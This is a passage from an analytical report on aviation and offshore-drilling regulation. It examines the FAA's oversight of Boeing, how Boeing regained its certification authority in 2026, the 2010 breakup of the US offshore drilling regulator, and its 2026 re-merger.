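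These audit figures all end in September 2023, before the FAA added inspectors and reviewed Boeing's recovery plan. They are strong evidence of how oversight worked before the door-plug accident, but weaker evidence of how it works in 2026.

### Complaints of pressure

The auditors also reviewed 34 allegations of interference with unit members that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The agency had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

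Boeing and the FAA both caused the delay. Boeing at first took almost six months to tell the FAA about a case. After revising its procedures manual in June 2023, it took no more than seven days, but it still omitted details the FAA needed to judge its conclusions, so the agency had to request them in writing. In September 2023 the FAA added a second layer of internal review, which raised its own time limit from 30 days to 75.

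The figures don't show how many of the allegations were true, but a unit member who complained could expect to wait about a year for an answer while still working for the company. That wait may discourage members from reporting a manager.

### The first attempt to return Boeing's authority

In August 2023, with many of these complaints unresolved, FAA oversight officials asked to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. Yet FAA managers told the auditors that unit members were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before delivering an aircraft. The managers behind the request did not know about the open investigations, even though the FAA had put its Boeing offices under one reporting structure that March.

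The official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality over more than 900 inspections. The auditors analysed the official's 737 data and found that the average number of issues per inspection had instead risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections. The rise in the 737 count may reflect closer inspection rather than worse aircraft, but it is hard to read as steady improvement.

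The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority, but it could not produce them. Without criteria set in advance, officials who favour a return can choose whichever measure supports it. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out.

### The sixteen recommendations

The auditors made 16 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. All 16 were open at publication, because the inspector general keeps a recommendation open until the agency has finished the work. The FAA set itself these dates:

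| Target date | What the FAA agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Make Boeing report allegations of pressure in enough detail |
| 30 September 2025 | Write guidance on assessing risk inside factories; respond formally to joint FAA–industry reviews; evaluate root causes properly; check Boeing's safety management system periodically; set measurable criteria for returning authority; deal with delays in pressure cases; improve communication between FAA offices |
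| 31 March 2026 | Plan audits so that they cover production comprehensively; define isolated and systemic faults clearly; review first article inspections |
| 30 September 2027 | Assess and improve the audit database; evaluate Boeing's risk assessments of suppliers; work out how many supplier audits are needed; assess and improve the system for tracking deadlines and repeated faults |
| 31 March 2028 | Train inspectors in the new guidance and systems |

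Eleven of the 16 recommendations were due by the end of March 2026, but a target date does not show that the inspector general has closed any of them. The other five include the tools for recognising repeated faults, and the NTSB later connected weakness in this area to the door plug. When the FAA returned Boeing's authority in July 2026, the target date for those tools was more than a year away.

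### How Boeing got its authority back

In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing's unit members issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA had promised to produce by that month specific and measurable criteria for returning this authority to Boeing.

On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could resume issuing certificates for all new aircraft of both types, citing eight months of data that showed consistent production quality (FAA, 2026). *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the decision took effect on 20 July and that the FAA had found its own inspection results similar to Boeing's.

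The alternating weeks were an improvement on the 2023 request. Supporters of that request had argued that the FAA could not judge Boeing's protections against pressure until Boeing employees resumed final inspections. A shared schedule let the FAA watch them without giving up all its own inspections. It also let the FAA compare the two groups over the same months, so a gradual change in factory quality would have affected both about equally. If unit members had routinely ignored the kinds of defects that FAA inspectors reported, there should have been fewer findings in Boeing's weeks.

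But the comparison could miss a lot, because everyone involved knew which weeks Boeing was responsible for and that the company's authority was at stake. Unit members therefore had good reason to be thorough, as their managers did to leave them alone. Eight months of good conduct under those conditions is weak evidence of what will happen when Boeing is behind on deliveries and the FAA no longer inspects every other week.

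Similar results also do not show that either group was finding the important faults, because the results would still match if both groups missed the same ones. FAA inspectors had sole charge of the final inspection when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory without its door plug bolts.

Rare faults also make the two groups hard to compare. Suppose one aircraft in 500 leaves the line with a dangerous defect, and each group inspects 200 aircraft. There is about a 45 per cent chance that none of the 400 has the defect, in which case the comparison cannot show which group would have caught it. An average count of findings mostly reflects common, minor problems.

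A fair test would also divide the aircraft at random, or at least stop Boeing from moving a troublesome aircraft from one week to another. Unit members now need the same protection that scheduling rules provided when the FAA took over final inspections. Those rules stopped Boeing from presenting aircraft without notice, which the auditors thought had reduced the scope for pressure.

The FAA also learned nothing from the comparison about how Boeing approves designs. MCAS failed because of its design, so building every MAX exactly to that design would not have made it safer. Boeing kept its delegated authority over design work throughout the years when it could not issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. The FAA therefore took back, tested and returned Boeing's authority to issue those certificates, although the failure before the two crashes had been in design approval.

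### Was the return justified?

The FAA's best argument is that its inspectors will spend more of their time finding risks earlier in the manufacturing process. Bryan Bedford, the FAA administrator, said they would do this while continuing to monitor production. Watching workers close up a fuselage may do more good than signing for the finished aircraft. The door plug case supports this approach, since workers left out the bolts well before final inspection. So does the 2024 audit, which found thousands of assembly processes and no reliable record of which ones the FAA had checked.

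That argument holds only if the FAA moves the inspectors and can tell them where to go. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation's acting inspector general told Congress that staff shortages were making it hard for the FAA to complete its required safety inspections. *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (Behm, 2026) reports that a third of inspector posts were vacant at the office that oversees United Airlines, and that the agency sometimes did inspections virtually when an inspector would normally need to be there in person. This evidence concerns airlines, not factories, but the FAA has to find experienced inspectors for both.

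After the 2024 audit, Senator Tammy Duckworth, who then chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, accused the FAA of trying to recreate permissive policies that had let Boeing sell flawed aircraft (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*). Her charge was harsher than the audit, which recommended criteria for returning authority to Boeing and did not oppose doing so. The audit's evidence about pressure is harder to answer, because the FAA has since handed back the inspection where its own managers thought unit members were most vulnerable. The expert panel had also found that Boeing could still punish those members through their pay.

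Returning the authority to Boeing is defensible on balance, but the FAA could have made it safer at little cost by continuing to inspect a random share of finished aircraft without telling Boeing in advance which ones. The comparison would then continue after Boeing had regained the authority, and the results would mean more because Boeing would no longer be trying to win it back. It would also help if the FAA published how large a difference would lead it to withdraw the authority, because "consistent" and "comparable" commit the agency to very little.

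### New designs and the proposals of 2026

The July decision does not approve new designs, so it cannot apply to the MAX 7 or MAX 10 until each has a type certificate. These are the delayed versions for which Congress relaxed its alerting deadline in 2022. Members of Boeing's engineering unit can make findings that support a type certificate, so these two aircraft are a better test of the 2020 reforms than the alternating weeks.

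The FAA has also proposed to modernise some of its standards for airliners and their engines, a change it describes as deregulatory. It expects the proposal to cut the cost and time of certification while maintaining or raising the level of safety, partly by reducing the need for "special conditions", which are requirements the FAA writes for novel features that its ordinary rules do not cover. There is a good case for this once a technology is common, because writing the same condition for each new aircraft wastes the time of scarce specialists. But writing a special condition also obliges FAA engineers to think about an unusual feature. If a general standard replaces it, the FAA may be more willing to treat the work as routine and delegate it.

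Congress is also considering a bill on certifying air taxis and similar new aircraft, but not airliners. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act would have the FAA publish expected timelines for the main steps in certification and brief Congress on how well it meets them. A Senate committee approved the bill on 22 July 2026, two days after Boeing's authority returned, with three senators recorded against it. The committee had amended the bill to make the timelines non-binding, but they would still bring back a mild form of the pressure for speed that Congress removed for airliners in 2020.

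A more promising provision of the same bill would require the FAA to publish guidance for these aircraft that separates routine findings from safety-critical ones and sets criteria for the people who may act on the agency's behalf. The 2020 Act left that distinction for airliners largely to the FAA's judgement. A published list would let outsiders see when the agency moved a finding from one category to the other, provided that the FAA's own engineers drew up the list rather than the companies seeking certification.

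## What did the breakup of the US offshore drilling regulator change?

The Department of the Interior divided the Minerals Management Service into three bodies but left the law on offshore drilling unchanged, whereas Congress later kept the FAA whole and changed the law it worked under. After the breakup, the people who policed drilling no longer worked for the agency that collected revenue from drilling. However, they gained no new powers, and the same assistant secretary still supervised both safety and leasing. The department also issued much stricter safety rules in these years, which probably did more than the breakup to make drilling safer.

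### One agency becomes three

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed Order 3299 on 19 May 2010, while oil was still flowing from the well. The Minerals Management Service was collecting about $13 billion a year, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). The Department of the Interior (2010) promised the agency's 1,700 employees that those who worked hard and behaved properly need not fear for their jobs, so the new bodies would start with largely the same people.

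The breakup took sixteen months. In June 2010 the department renamed the agency the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, an interim body under a new director, Michael Bromwich. On 1 October 2010 the revenue staff moved to a separate Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) with its own director. For another year the interim bureau both leased the seabed and regulated drilling.

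The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Completes Reorganization of the Former MMS* (2011) describes the final step, which took effect on 1 October 2011. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), led by Tommy Beaudreau, took over leasing, environmental studies and the review of companies' exploration plans. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over drilling permits, inspections and safety rules. Bromwich led BSEE while the department looked for a permanent director.

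The reporting lines limited how independent BSEE could be. Under the amended order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), ONRR answered to the Assistant Secretary for Policy, Management and Budget, while BOEM and BSEE both answered to the Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management. The official above BSEE was therefore also responsible for leasing, even when a safety decision threatened to delay a lease or a well.

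BSEE could inspect rigs, summon witnesses, fine companies, and suspend or cancel their operations, but the Minerals Management Service had already held all of these powers. Salazar acted under a 1950 plan for reorganising the department, which let him move functions between offices but not create new functions. The break-up therefore did not change the regulator's legal power to refuse or stop an activity, which is the first test of independence.

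### What the oil spill commission recommended

President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling in May 2010, and it reported in January 2011. Its members approved of the break-up but wanted to go further. "We think it's not enough," co-chair William Reilly said in KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011).

The commission wanted a safety agency that stayed inside the Department of the Interior but had its own founding statute. The president would appoint an engineer or other technical expert to lead it for five or six years, subject to Senate confirmation, so a director could stay in office after that president left. Fees from the oil industry would fund the agency, and it would pay its technical staff on a scale like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. The table compares the main recommendations with what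 happened.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Found the safety agency by statute | Congress did not pass one |
| Give its director a fixed term | The order set no term |
| Fund it from industry fees | Congress did not adopt this, but increased BSEE's budget |
| Put one agency in charge of safety on rigs, platforms and pipelines | The Coast Guard and the federal pipeline regulator kept parts of the work |
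| Require a "safety case" for high-risk drilling | The department required safety management systems instead |
| Require regular outside audits of safety management | The department adopted this |
| Protect offshore whistleblowers by law | Congress did not act |
| Create an industry safety institute separate from the lobby | The industry founded one inside its main trade association |

The department could not have adopted several of these alone. The commission had expected the Secretary to start the reorganisation by order and then ask Congress to make it permanent. In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill containing many of the changes that the commission later recommended, but the Senate did not act on it.

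In Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2012), seven former commissioners found BOEM and BSEE "not completely independent", but accepted that the department had strong budgetary and operational reasons for the structure it chose. They praised the new bureaus' leaders. Their main complaint was that Congress had not written the break-up into law.

Fees might have protected BSEE's budget from a hostile Congress, but in early 2011 the industry's inspection fees came to about $10 million a year, roughly 3 per cent of the interim bureau's budget. Relying on fees also gives a regulator a reason to want more drilling, because its income depends on how much takes place. A fixed term for the director does not carry that risk, so its absence is harder to defend.

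### Safety management becomes compulsory

The interim bureau issued the two main post-disaster rules in the autumn of 2010, a year before BSEE existed. One of them, the Workplace Safety Rule, required every offshore operator to run a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). Under a SEMS, a company must set out how it controls hazards in its equipment, working practices and supervision of contractors.

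According to the commission, the Minerals Management Service tried under several administrations to require these systems and gave up because of industry opposition. It also proposed that companies report more of their accidents, but dropped the proposal after the White House budget office agreed with the industry about the cost. The agency had deferred to industry in many other matters, but the pressure that stopped these two reforms came from outside the agency. Separating its revenue staff from its safety staff would not have removed that pressure.

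The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), a study by an expert committee, describes compulsory SEMS as potentially the most significant safety reform after the blowout. The department took the rule's content from a recommended practice written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, and made it binding.

A second SEMS rule, in 2013, required accredited outside auditors to check each company's system. An earlier National Academies panel had advised using company employees from outside the audited facility, because it thought companies would act more readily on findings they regarded as their own. BSEE chose outsiders, presumably because the public would trust them more. But the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body inside the American Petroleum Institute, devised the process for accrediting them,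 so the auditors are less clearly independent of the industry than of the companies they audit.

Ten years after the blowout, the third round of audits showed progress in how companies used SEMS, though some companies still took it much more seriously than others. Operators must send BSEE a plan for correcting any deficiency the auditors find, but the plan need not address the deficiency's root cause. BSEE has done some audits itself, but the National Academies reported that the agency had not yet built a group of its own accredited auditors.

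Contractors do at least 80 per cent of the work offshore, but BSEE cannot require them to follow the SEMS rules because its authority covers only the companies that hold leases. Instead, it holds those companies responsible for what their contractors do. The lack of direct authority over contractors is a serious gap, since the commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two of its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. North Sea regulators can regulate contractors directly.

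They also use the safety case, under which a company must show in detail how it will identify and manage the hazards of a particular operation. The company may not begin the operation until the regulator has reviewed the safety case, and inspectors then check whether the company follows it. SEMS requires a general system but no such review before each operation. The difference is smaller in deep water, where the United States has long required operators to submit plans through a similar process.

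### Blowout preventers and outside verification

A blowout preventer is a stack of valves at the top of a well that should seal it if the crew loses control. When the Deepwater Horizon was drilling the Macondo well, the blowout preventer failed, and BP took three months to stop the oil. The interim bureau's other 2010 rule, the Drilling Safety Rule, set tougher standards for well design, cementing and blowout preventers. Companies needed a professional engineer to certify the drilling plan and an engineer to certify that the blowout preventer met the new standards. They also had to keep at least two barriers in place while completing a well, whereas Macondo had only one.

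BSEE inspectors must now be on the rig to watch the blowout preventer being tested before drilling begins. They see for themselves the equipment and how well the crew handles it, as the third test of independence requires. For deepwater wells, the company must also show that it has access to equipment for capping a blowout, which two industry groups now keep ready.

BSEE brought much of this together in its 2016 Well Control Rule. The rule required more capable blowout preventers, set time limits for testing and updating them, and made companies report when the devices failed. It also set a minimum safety margin for the pressure that drillers maintain in a well and, in some cases, required staff on shore to monitor well data in real time. The day before the rule was announced, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, had published its conclusion that the offshore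 reforms fell short, as Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB* (2016) reported.

In 2019 BSEE revised the rule in response to proposals from the industry. Companies could ask BSEE to approve exceptions to the fixed pressure margin and to the monitoring requirement. The National Academies described the changes as a way to remove unnecessary and overlapping requirements while keeping the important reforms. A single margin can be wrong for a particular well, but an exception depends on the judgement of an official under pressure to approve the well, and outsiders can check a published number far more easily. BSEE proposed further changes in 2022 and issued another revision in 2023.

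In 2018, however, BSEE dropped a 2016 requirement that a third party confirm that safety equipment on producing wells suited the most extreme conditions it might face. When the Department of the Interior merged BOEM and BSEE in July 2026, it listed "independent third-party verification mechanisms" among the reforms that remained in force. The outside SEMS audits are one example, but the phrase is too general to show that the equipment check was dropped.

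### More inspectors, but a slow start at headquarters

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) had far more people to send offshore than its predecessor. According to its *Reforms*, the number of inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico rose from 55 in April 2010 to 92 in 2016, and the number of engineers rose from 106 in 2011 to 129 in 2016. Inspectors also began to specialise in either wells or production. The commission had given its advice on pay so that the regulator could compete with oil companies for experienced engineers, but BSEE published these numbers without salaries, so they don't show whether it could.

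In 2025 the department carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures, or roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures it oversees. As with the FAA's factory audits, however, a large number of inspections is weak evidence that inspectors looked at the right things. BSEE asked for advice on this, which led to the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021). According to the later National Academies study, the 2021 report found that inspectors still concentrated too heavily on physical equipment, a decade after an accident that investigators had blamed largely on poor management.

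BSEE also had trouble managing its own reforms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had added the management of federal oil and gas to its list of high-risk programmes in February 2011. BSEE began restructuring in October 2013 to run its programmes nationally. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the restructuring had done little to improve BSEE's investigations, which still followed policies from before the blowout.

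Rusco (2017) listed other weaknesses in testimony to Congress, *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight*. BSEE could not analyse data on offshore incidents and had not set criteria for using its enforcement tools. It had also reversed some of the measures it took after the blowout to check that companies met environmental standards. In February 2017 GAO had added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its high-risk list.

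In 2012 BSEE started work on choosing inspections according to risk, using a model built by Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre. Headquarters consulted few of the staff in the Gulf who had tried something similar, and discovered the model's faults only when it ran a trial in 2015. BSEE scaled the project back after the trial produced poor results. BSEE had also recognised by 2012 that it needed to measure its own performance, but after three attempts it had no measures in use by March 2017.

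The break-up contributed to these troubles. Officials told GAO that poor communication had damaged trust between headquarters and the regions. They added that the reorganisation had created the headquarters, so its staff had few existing relationships with people in the field. The reform had solved one organisational problem but created this one, which took years to fix.

BSEE did recover, and GAO later removed offshore oversight from its high-risk list after a programme of more than 180 actions, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List*. The council is a trade association, but GAO had been a persistent critic and had no obvious reason to be lenient. By 2022 BSEE had begun risk-based inspections, though it still chose targets mainly from earlier inspection results rather than with a working risk model.

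Funding for operations, safety and regulation at the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) rose slightly, from about $160 million in 2024 to nearly $162 million in 2025, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Justification* (2025). Over the same year, its funding for environmental enforcement fell by 44 per cent, from $5.6 million to $3.1 million. BSEE asked for $3.5 million for this work in 2026.

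### When enforcement could bankrupt a company

Companies must eventually plug their old wells and remove their platforms. The work is expensive and produces no oil, so it is a good test of whether a safety regulator will impose costs. The Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's Decommissioning Program* reports that BSEE had not implemented national policies for this work. Senior managers explained that enforcing the requirements might bankrupt many operators. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* calls for stronger enforcement of decommissioning deadlines and warns that ageing platforms can topple in storms and spill oil.

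The managers faced a dilemma. A bankrupt company won't do the removal work, and the government may then have to pay for it. But delay makes the work more dangerous and more expensive, and it favours companies that have put off their obligations. By this time BSEE collected no oil revenue and its main task was safety, yet its managers still held back from enforcing the rules out of concern for the companies' finances.

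### Has drilling become safer?

Accident counts alone are not enough to judge whether the breakup made offshore drilling safer, because accidents also fall when companies do less. A rate would be more useful, such as losses of well control per thousand wells drilled or deaths per million hours worked. In about the eleven years after the blowout, companies removed more than 1,800 old platforms from shallow water. The National Academies committee thought the removals had reduced injuries and minor spills, but attributed them to economics rather than safety policy.

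The figures from before the blowout are a poor baseline too. The Gulf had 79 reported losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, or five to six a year, but comparing that number with later ones requires knowing how many wells were drilled in each period. The commission also noted that, among comparable countries, the United States reported the highest death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest injury rate. Deaths are hard to hide, so companies probably failed to report many injuries.

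In 2023 the National Academies committee could not find a clear trend. Fires and leaks were generally low but varied a lot from year to year, and newer indicators had not been tracked for long enough to show one. The committee therefore relied on the judgement of its members, who rated 15 aspects of risk management on a five-level scale for the time of the blowout and for the present. They concluded that most of the industry had improved considerably and was approaching the middle of the scale. Their experience gives this conclusion some weight, but they knew which reforms had taken place and could easily have inferred from new safety systems that safety had improved.

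The absence of another disaster on the same scale is also weak evidence that the reforms worked. If such a blowout happens on average once in 30 years, there would be an almost 60 per cent chance of going 16 years without one even if the reforms had no effect.

Better reporting would help. BSEE pays for SafeOCS, a neutral body that collects compulsory and voluntary safety data. By July 2022 companies responsible for 92 per cent of offshore production were contributing voluntarily, but workers still rarely reported directly. The aviation system on which SafeOCS is modelled receives about 100,000 reports a year. It gives people who report their own mistakes legal protection that offshore workers do not have. The commission's recommendation on whistleblowers would have dealt with part of this problem.

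### The break-up or the rules?

The timing helps somewhat to separate their effects. The interim bureau made SEMS compulsory and tightened the drilling standards while it was still responsible for leasing, so neither reform needed a separate safety bureau. The industry had defeated earlier proposals, but that was before eleven people died and the country watched the oil spread for months.

The National Academies committee's explanation is consistent with this. It credited the improvement to SEMS, the rules on well control and production equipment, better data, training and risk-based inspections. It counted the creation of BSEE among the important reforms but did not list it as a cause of the improvement. It also said that nobody had presented compelling evidence that BSEE or the Minerals Management Service had acted inappropriately in overseeing the industry. This is hard to reconcile with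 the commission's account of an agency that tended to defer to industry, unless "inappropriately" means something close to misconduct, which an agency can avoid while still deferring too often.

Some people who know the system well think the breakup did harm. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore regulation, argues that leasing, permitting and inspection are too closely linked to separate, and that dividing them is a safety risk. GAO's findings about the new headquarters lend this some support, but they concern delay and mistrust inside BSEE and do not connect the division to any accident.

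The break-up took revenue collection away from the safety regulator and gave BSEE a director who could concentrate on safety, which no drilling rule could have done. That focus may have helped BSEE finish the Well Control Rule in 2016 and win money for more inspectors, though Congress might have funded them after such a disaster anyway. But BSEE relaxed its rules in 2018 and 2019, after a new president took office promising more domestic oil and gas. A director with a fixed term, at an agency established by statute, might have resisted some of those changes, or at least had to explain them to Congress.

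## Why could the offshore breakup be undone in 2026, and did it address the right fault?

A Secretary of the Interior could reverse the break-up because an earlier Secretary had carried it out by order and Congress had never written it into law. On 10 July 2026 Doug Burgum signed Order 3451, which merged BOEM, the leasing bureau, and BSEE, the safety bureau, into a new Marine Minerals Administration. How much this matters for safety depends on what was wrong with the old Minerals Management Service. The most detailed research on that agency suggests that the 2010 reformers overrated the conflict between collecting revenue and policing safety. Burgum kept those two functions apart but reunited leasing with safety, although there is better evidence of a conflict between them.

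### What the order merged and what it left alone

The order gave the new agency all the staff, functions and legal powers of the two bureaus. Its single director answers to the same assistant secretary as before. The Department of the Interior says that keeping royalty collection in the separate Office of Natural Resources Revenue will avoid any future conflict of interest over revenue. The safety rules remain in force.

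Under the old arrangement, if BSEE's director objected to something BOEM's director wanted, an assistant secretary had to settle the matter because the two directors held equal rank. Now one director can settle it inside the agency, and outsiders may never learn of the disagreement.

The department abolished the separate safety bureau before settling who in the new agency could overrule an inspector. Burgum gave the director nine months, until April 2027, to settle the agency's structure, review how it divides staff between inspection and leasing, and set "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. Until the director says otherwise, the old bureaus' managers may keep the authority they need to continue their work.

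Those decisions could still produce a reasonable agency. Walter Cruickshank, a former longtime offshore regulator, has said that safety could remain a focus if the department designs the agency properly, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), a news article reposted by Rep. Jared Huffman's office. A good design might let the head of safety halt work without the director's consent and make the director publish reasons for overruling a safety decision, though the order neither requires nor forbids these measures.

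The department argued for the merger mainly on grounds of efficiency, saying that the bureaus duplicated executives, computer systems and support staff, and that coordinating them was a burden. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, agreed in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two agencies administer one statute can cause inconsistency and delay. That is plausible, but the order contains no estimate of savings and no example of a permit or inspection harmed by the separation. Burgum had also told Congress in May that he was moving communications, technology and personnel staff into his own office, which would remove much of the duplication without putting leasing and safety under the same director.

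### Reorganisation by signature

Burgum relied on the same 1950 reorganisation plan that Salazar had used for the break-up. Secretary James Watt had also created the Minerals Management Service through a series of orders in 1982. A future Secretary could separate leasing and safety again just as quickly, and that split would be just as easy to reverse.

Congress had chances to make the separation permanent. In 2010 the House passed the CLEAR Act, which would have created separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue by statute, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2013 the House, by then under Republican control, passed the Offshore Energy and Jobs Act, which would also have put leasing and safety in separate agencies. But that bill also called for a large expansion of drilling, and the Senate did not take it up. Most House members of each party had therefore voted for a statutory separation,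 though in different bills.

The risk of relying on an order was obvious by June 2017, when *Trump said to mull combining agencies split after Gulf spill* (Dlouhy, 2017) reported that the first Trump administration was considering merging the offshore bureaus. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Ex-offshore drilling regulator "baffled" by Interior plans* (2017), Ryan Zinke, then Interior Secretary, said many people thought the break-up was "an overreaction". Current and former employees told Type Investigations (2018) that Zinke had favoured a merger before anyone had drafted an analysis. In February 2018 he promised a decision within 90 days, but the department then said nothing more about it.

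In a report on a merger, quoted in The Nation's *How Far Will the Trump Administration Go to Loosen Offshore Drilling Rules?*, the department's own staff warned that a complete reorganisation would probably make the public think "we are undoing the post-Deepwater Horizon safety reforms". That worry may have saved the split in 2018, but it did not prevent its reversal in 2026.

In April 2026, after the department announced its plan, Senator Jeff Merkley accused Burgum of ignoring a legal duty to notify Congress in advance. Even if Merkley was right, that duty would not have let Congress block the plan. On 8 July four Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate whether a merger would weaken oversight. Burgum signed the order two days later, before the office had decided whether to investigate.

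### More leasing with fewer people

The new agency has a growing workload and a shrinking staff. BOEM and BSEE together employed 1,500 people under President Biden and about 1,000 by the spring of 2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces An Outsize Challenge*, which republished an extract from an E&E News article. The 2027 budget request, summarised in the Interior Department's *Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), would fund 874 full-time posts. The full E&E News article, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, puts the proposed funding cut at 42 per cent. The House's spending bill proposed smaller cuts of 20 per cent for BOEM and 11 per cent for BSEE.

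Burgum told Congress that he wanted "more inspectors" and fewer people in support jobs. He could do that with a smaller total staff, so the number of inspectors will be better evidence than the size of the agency. In one discouraging early sign, BSEE's top safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment in late 2025 that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels" for the existing amount of leasing. After the comment made news, the administration put him on leave. Whatever its reasons, other officials may now hesitate to say publicly that they have too few staff.

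Congress recently ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). The agency also leases the seabed for mining, and on 19 November 2026 it auctioned 31 million acres near American Samoa at almost 20 cents an acre (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*). The buyer needs approval for a mining plan before it can extract anything, but the agency that will police this new industry is also trying to get it started.

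Old oil platforms present a similar problem. In September President Trump ordered the agency to set up a programme to make it easier to leave them in the sea as artificial reefs. Reefing can roughly halve the cost of removal, according to The Legal 500's *Federal Fisheries Executive Order Calls For Creation Of Fast-Track Platform Reef-in-Place Program* (2026). BSEE already ran a programme of this kind, and the reefs can provide habitat for marine life. But BSEE's managers had been reluctant to enforce removal duties for fear of bankrupting operators. The merged agency must now enforce those duties while also designing a cheaper alternative to removal.

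### Carrigan's challenge to the usual diagnosis

The department defended the merger by blaming the disaster mainly on companies' operational failures. Those failures are weak evidence about whether the regulator was well organised, because its job is to catch them. Critics point to the presidential commission, which found in 2011 that combining leasing and safety had confused the agency's goals and made it "more susceptible to outside pressures". The commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless".

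Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, doubts that the old agency's structure explains as much as its critics believe. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a dissertation that he later turned into a book, compared 144 federal agencies using the White House budget office's scores for how well government programmes performed, including whether they met their goals. Regulators that also had other duties did worse. In the book they scored 32 per cent below other regulators, according to a review by the Cato Institute.

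Carrigan accepts that agencies with competing mandates tend to perform poorly, but he questions the usual explanation. When he used staff surveys to account for how well employees understood the connection between their work and their agency's goals, the performance gap shrank by only about a seventh. He suggests that combined agencies may also struggle because their tasks are hard to coordinate, and that splitting an agency could make coordination harder.

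He then examined the Minerals Management Service. Its royalty collectors worked mainly in Colorado and its offshore regulators mainly near the Gulf. In 2008 Louisiana had 69 per cent of the agency's engineers and investigators but less than 1 per cent of its accountants and budget staff. The two groups worked together so badly that the offshore staff did not pass on companies' corrected production figures, which the royalty collectors needed to check payments. If the pursuit of revenue had taken over the regulators' work, they would probably have given the royalty collectors more help.

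Leasing and safety were much closer, in the same division and often in the same offices. Watt had combined them because splitting leasing and lease supervision between two agencies had caused what a congressional committee called "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Carrigan agrees that combining them created the conditions for conflict, but he argues that politicians decided which took priority. Congress reduced royalties in 1995 to encourage deepwater drilling, and in 2006 it told the agency to offer more than eight million acres in the Gulf within a year. Excluding budget hearings, agency staff testified at 16 congressional hearings on revenue from 1998 to 2009 and none on safety regulation. Carrigan argues that a separate safety agency would have faced the same demands for oil.

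### Does the argument hold up?

The record since 2010 partly supports Carrigan. The main safety rules came before leasing and safety were split into separate bureaus, and BSEE later relaxed some of its rules while it was a separate bureau. In both cases the political climate seems to have mattered more than how the agencies were organised.

His statistics are weaker evidence. The surveys measured whether employees understood their agency's goals, and an inspector can understand them while knowing that his superiors care more about production than safety. So unclear goals may explain little of the poor performance even if conflicting goals explain a lot. The scores also came from the White House, which had its own views about what agencies should do.

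The lack of hearings is ambiguous too. Carrigan reasons that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining regulation. But a Congress that wanted more oil had little reason to look for lax regulation, and without a major accident few voters would have asked it to.

The distance between Colorado and Louisiana makes it unlikely that inspectors were thinking about royalties when they visited a rig. It is much weaker evidence about the director, who was responsible for both sides, and Carrigan concedes that senior officials might have sacrificed regulation to revenue. His argument is more convincing on the agency's funding. From the 1990s Congress let the agency spend part of the rent from offshore leases, which critics saw as a reason for it to go easy on companies. Carrigan replies that the rent came only from leases not yet producing oil, and that Congress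 fixed the amount in advance. The new agency's funding raises the same question, since it expects to get $135.2 million of its $296.2 million budget from rents, inspection fees and other charges.

Some of the agency's problems came from local friendships between inspectors and people in the industry, which separating leasing from safety would not have changed. Inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets from companies they oversaw. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. The worst reported misconduct, however, was on the revenue side, where nine employees in a programme that collected royalties in the form of oil and gas accepted gifts from the industry.

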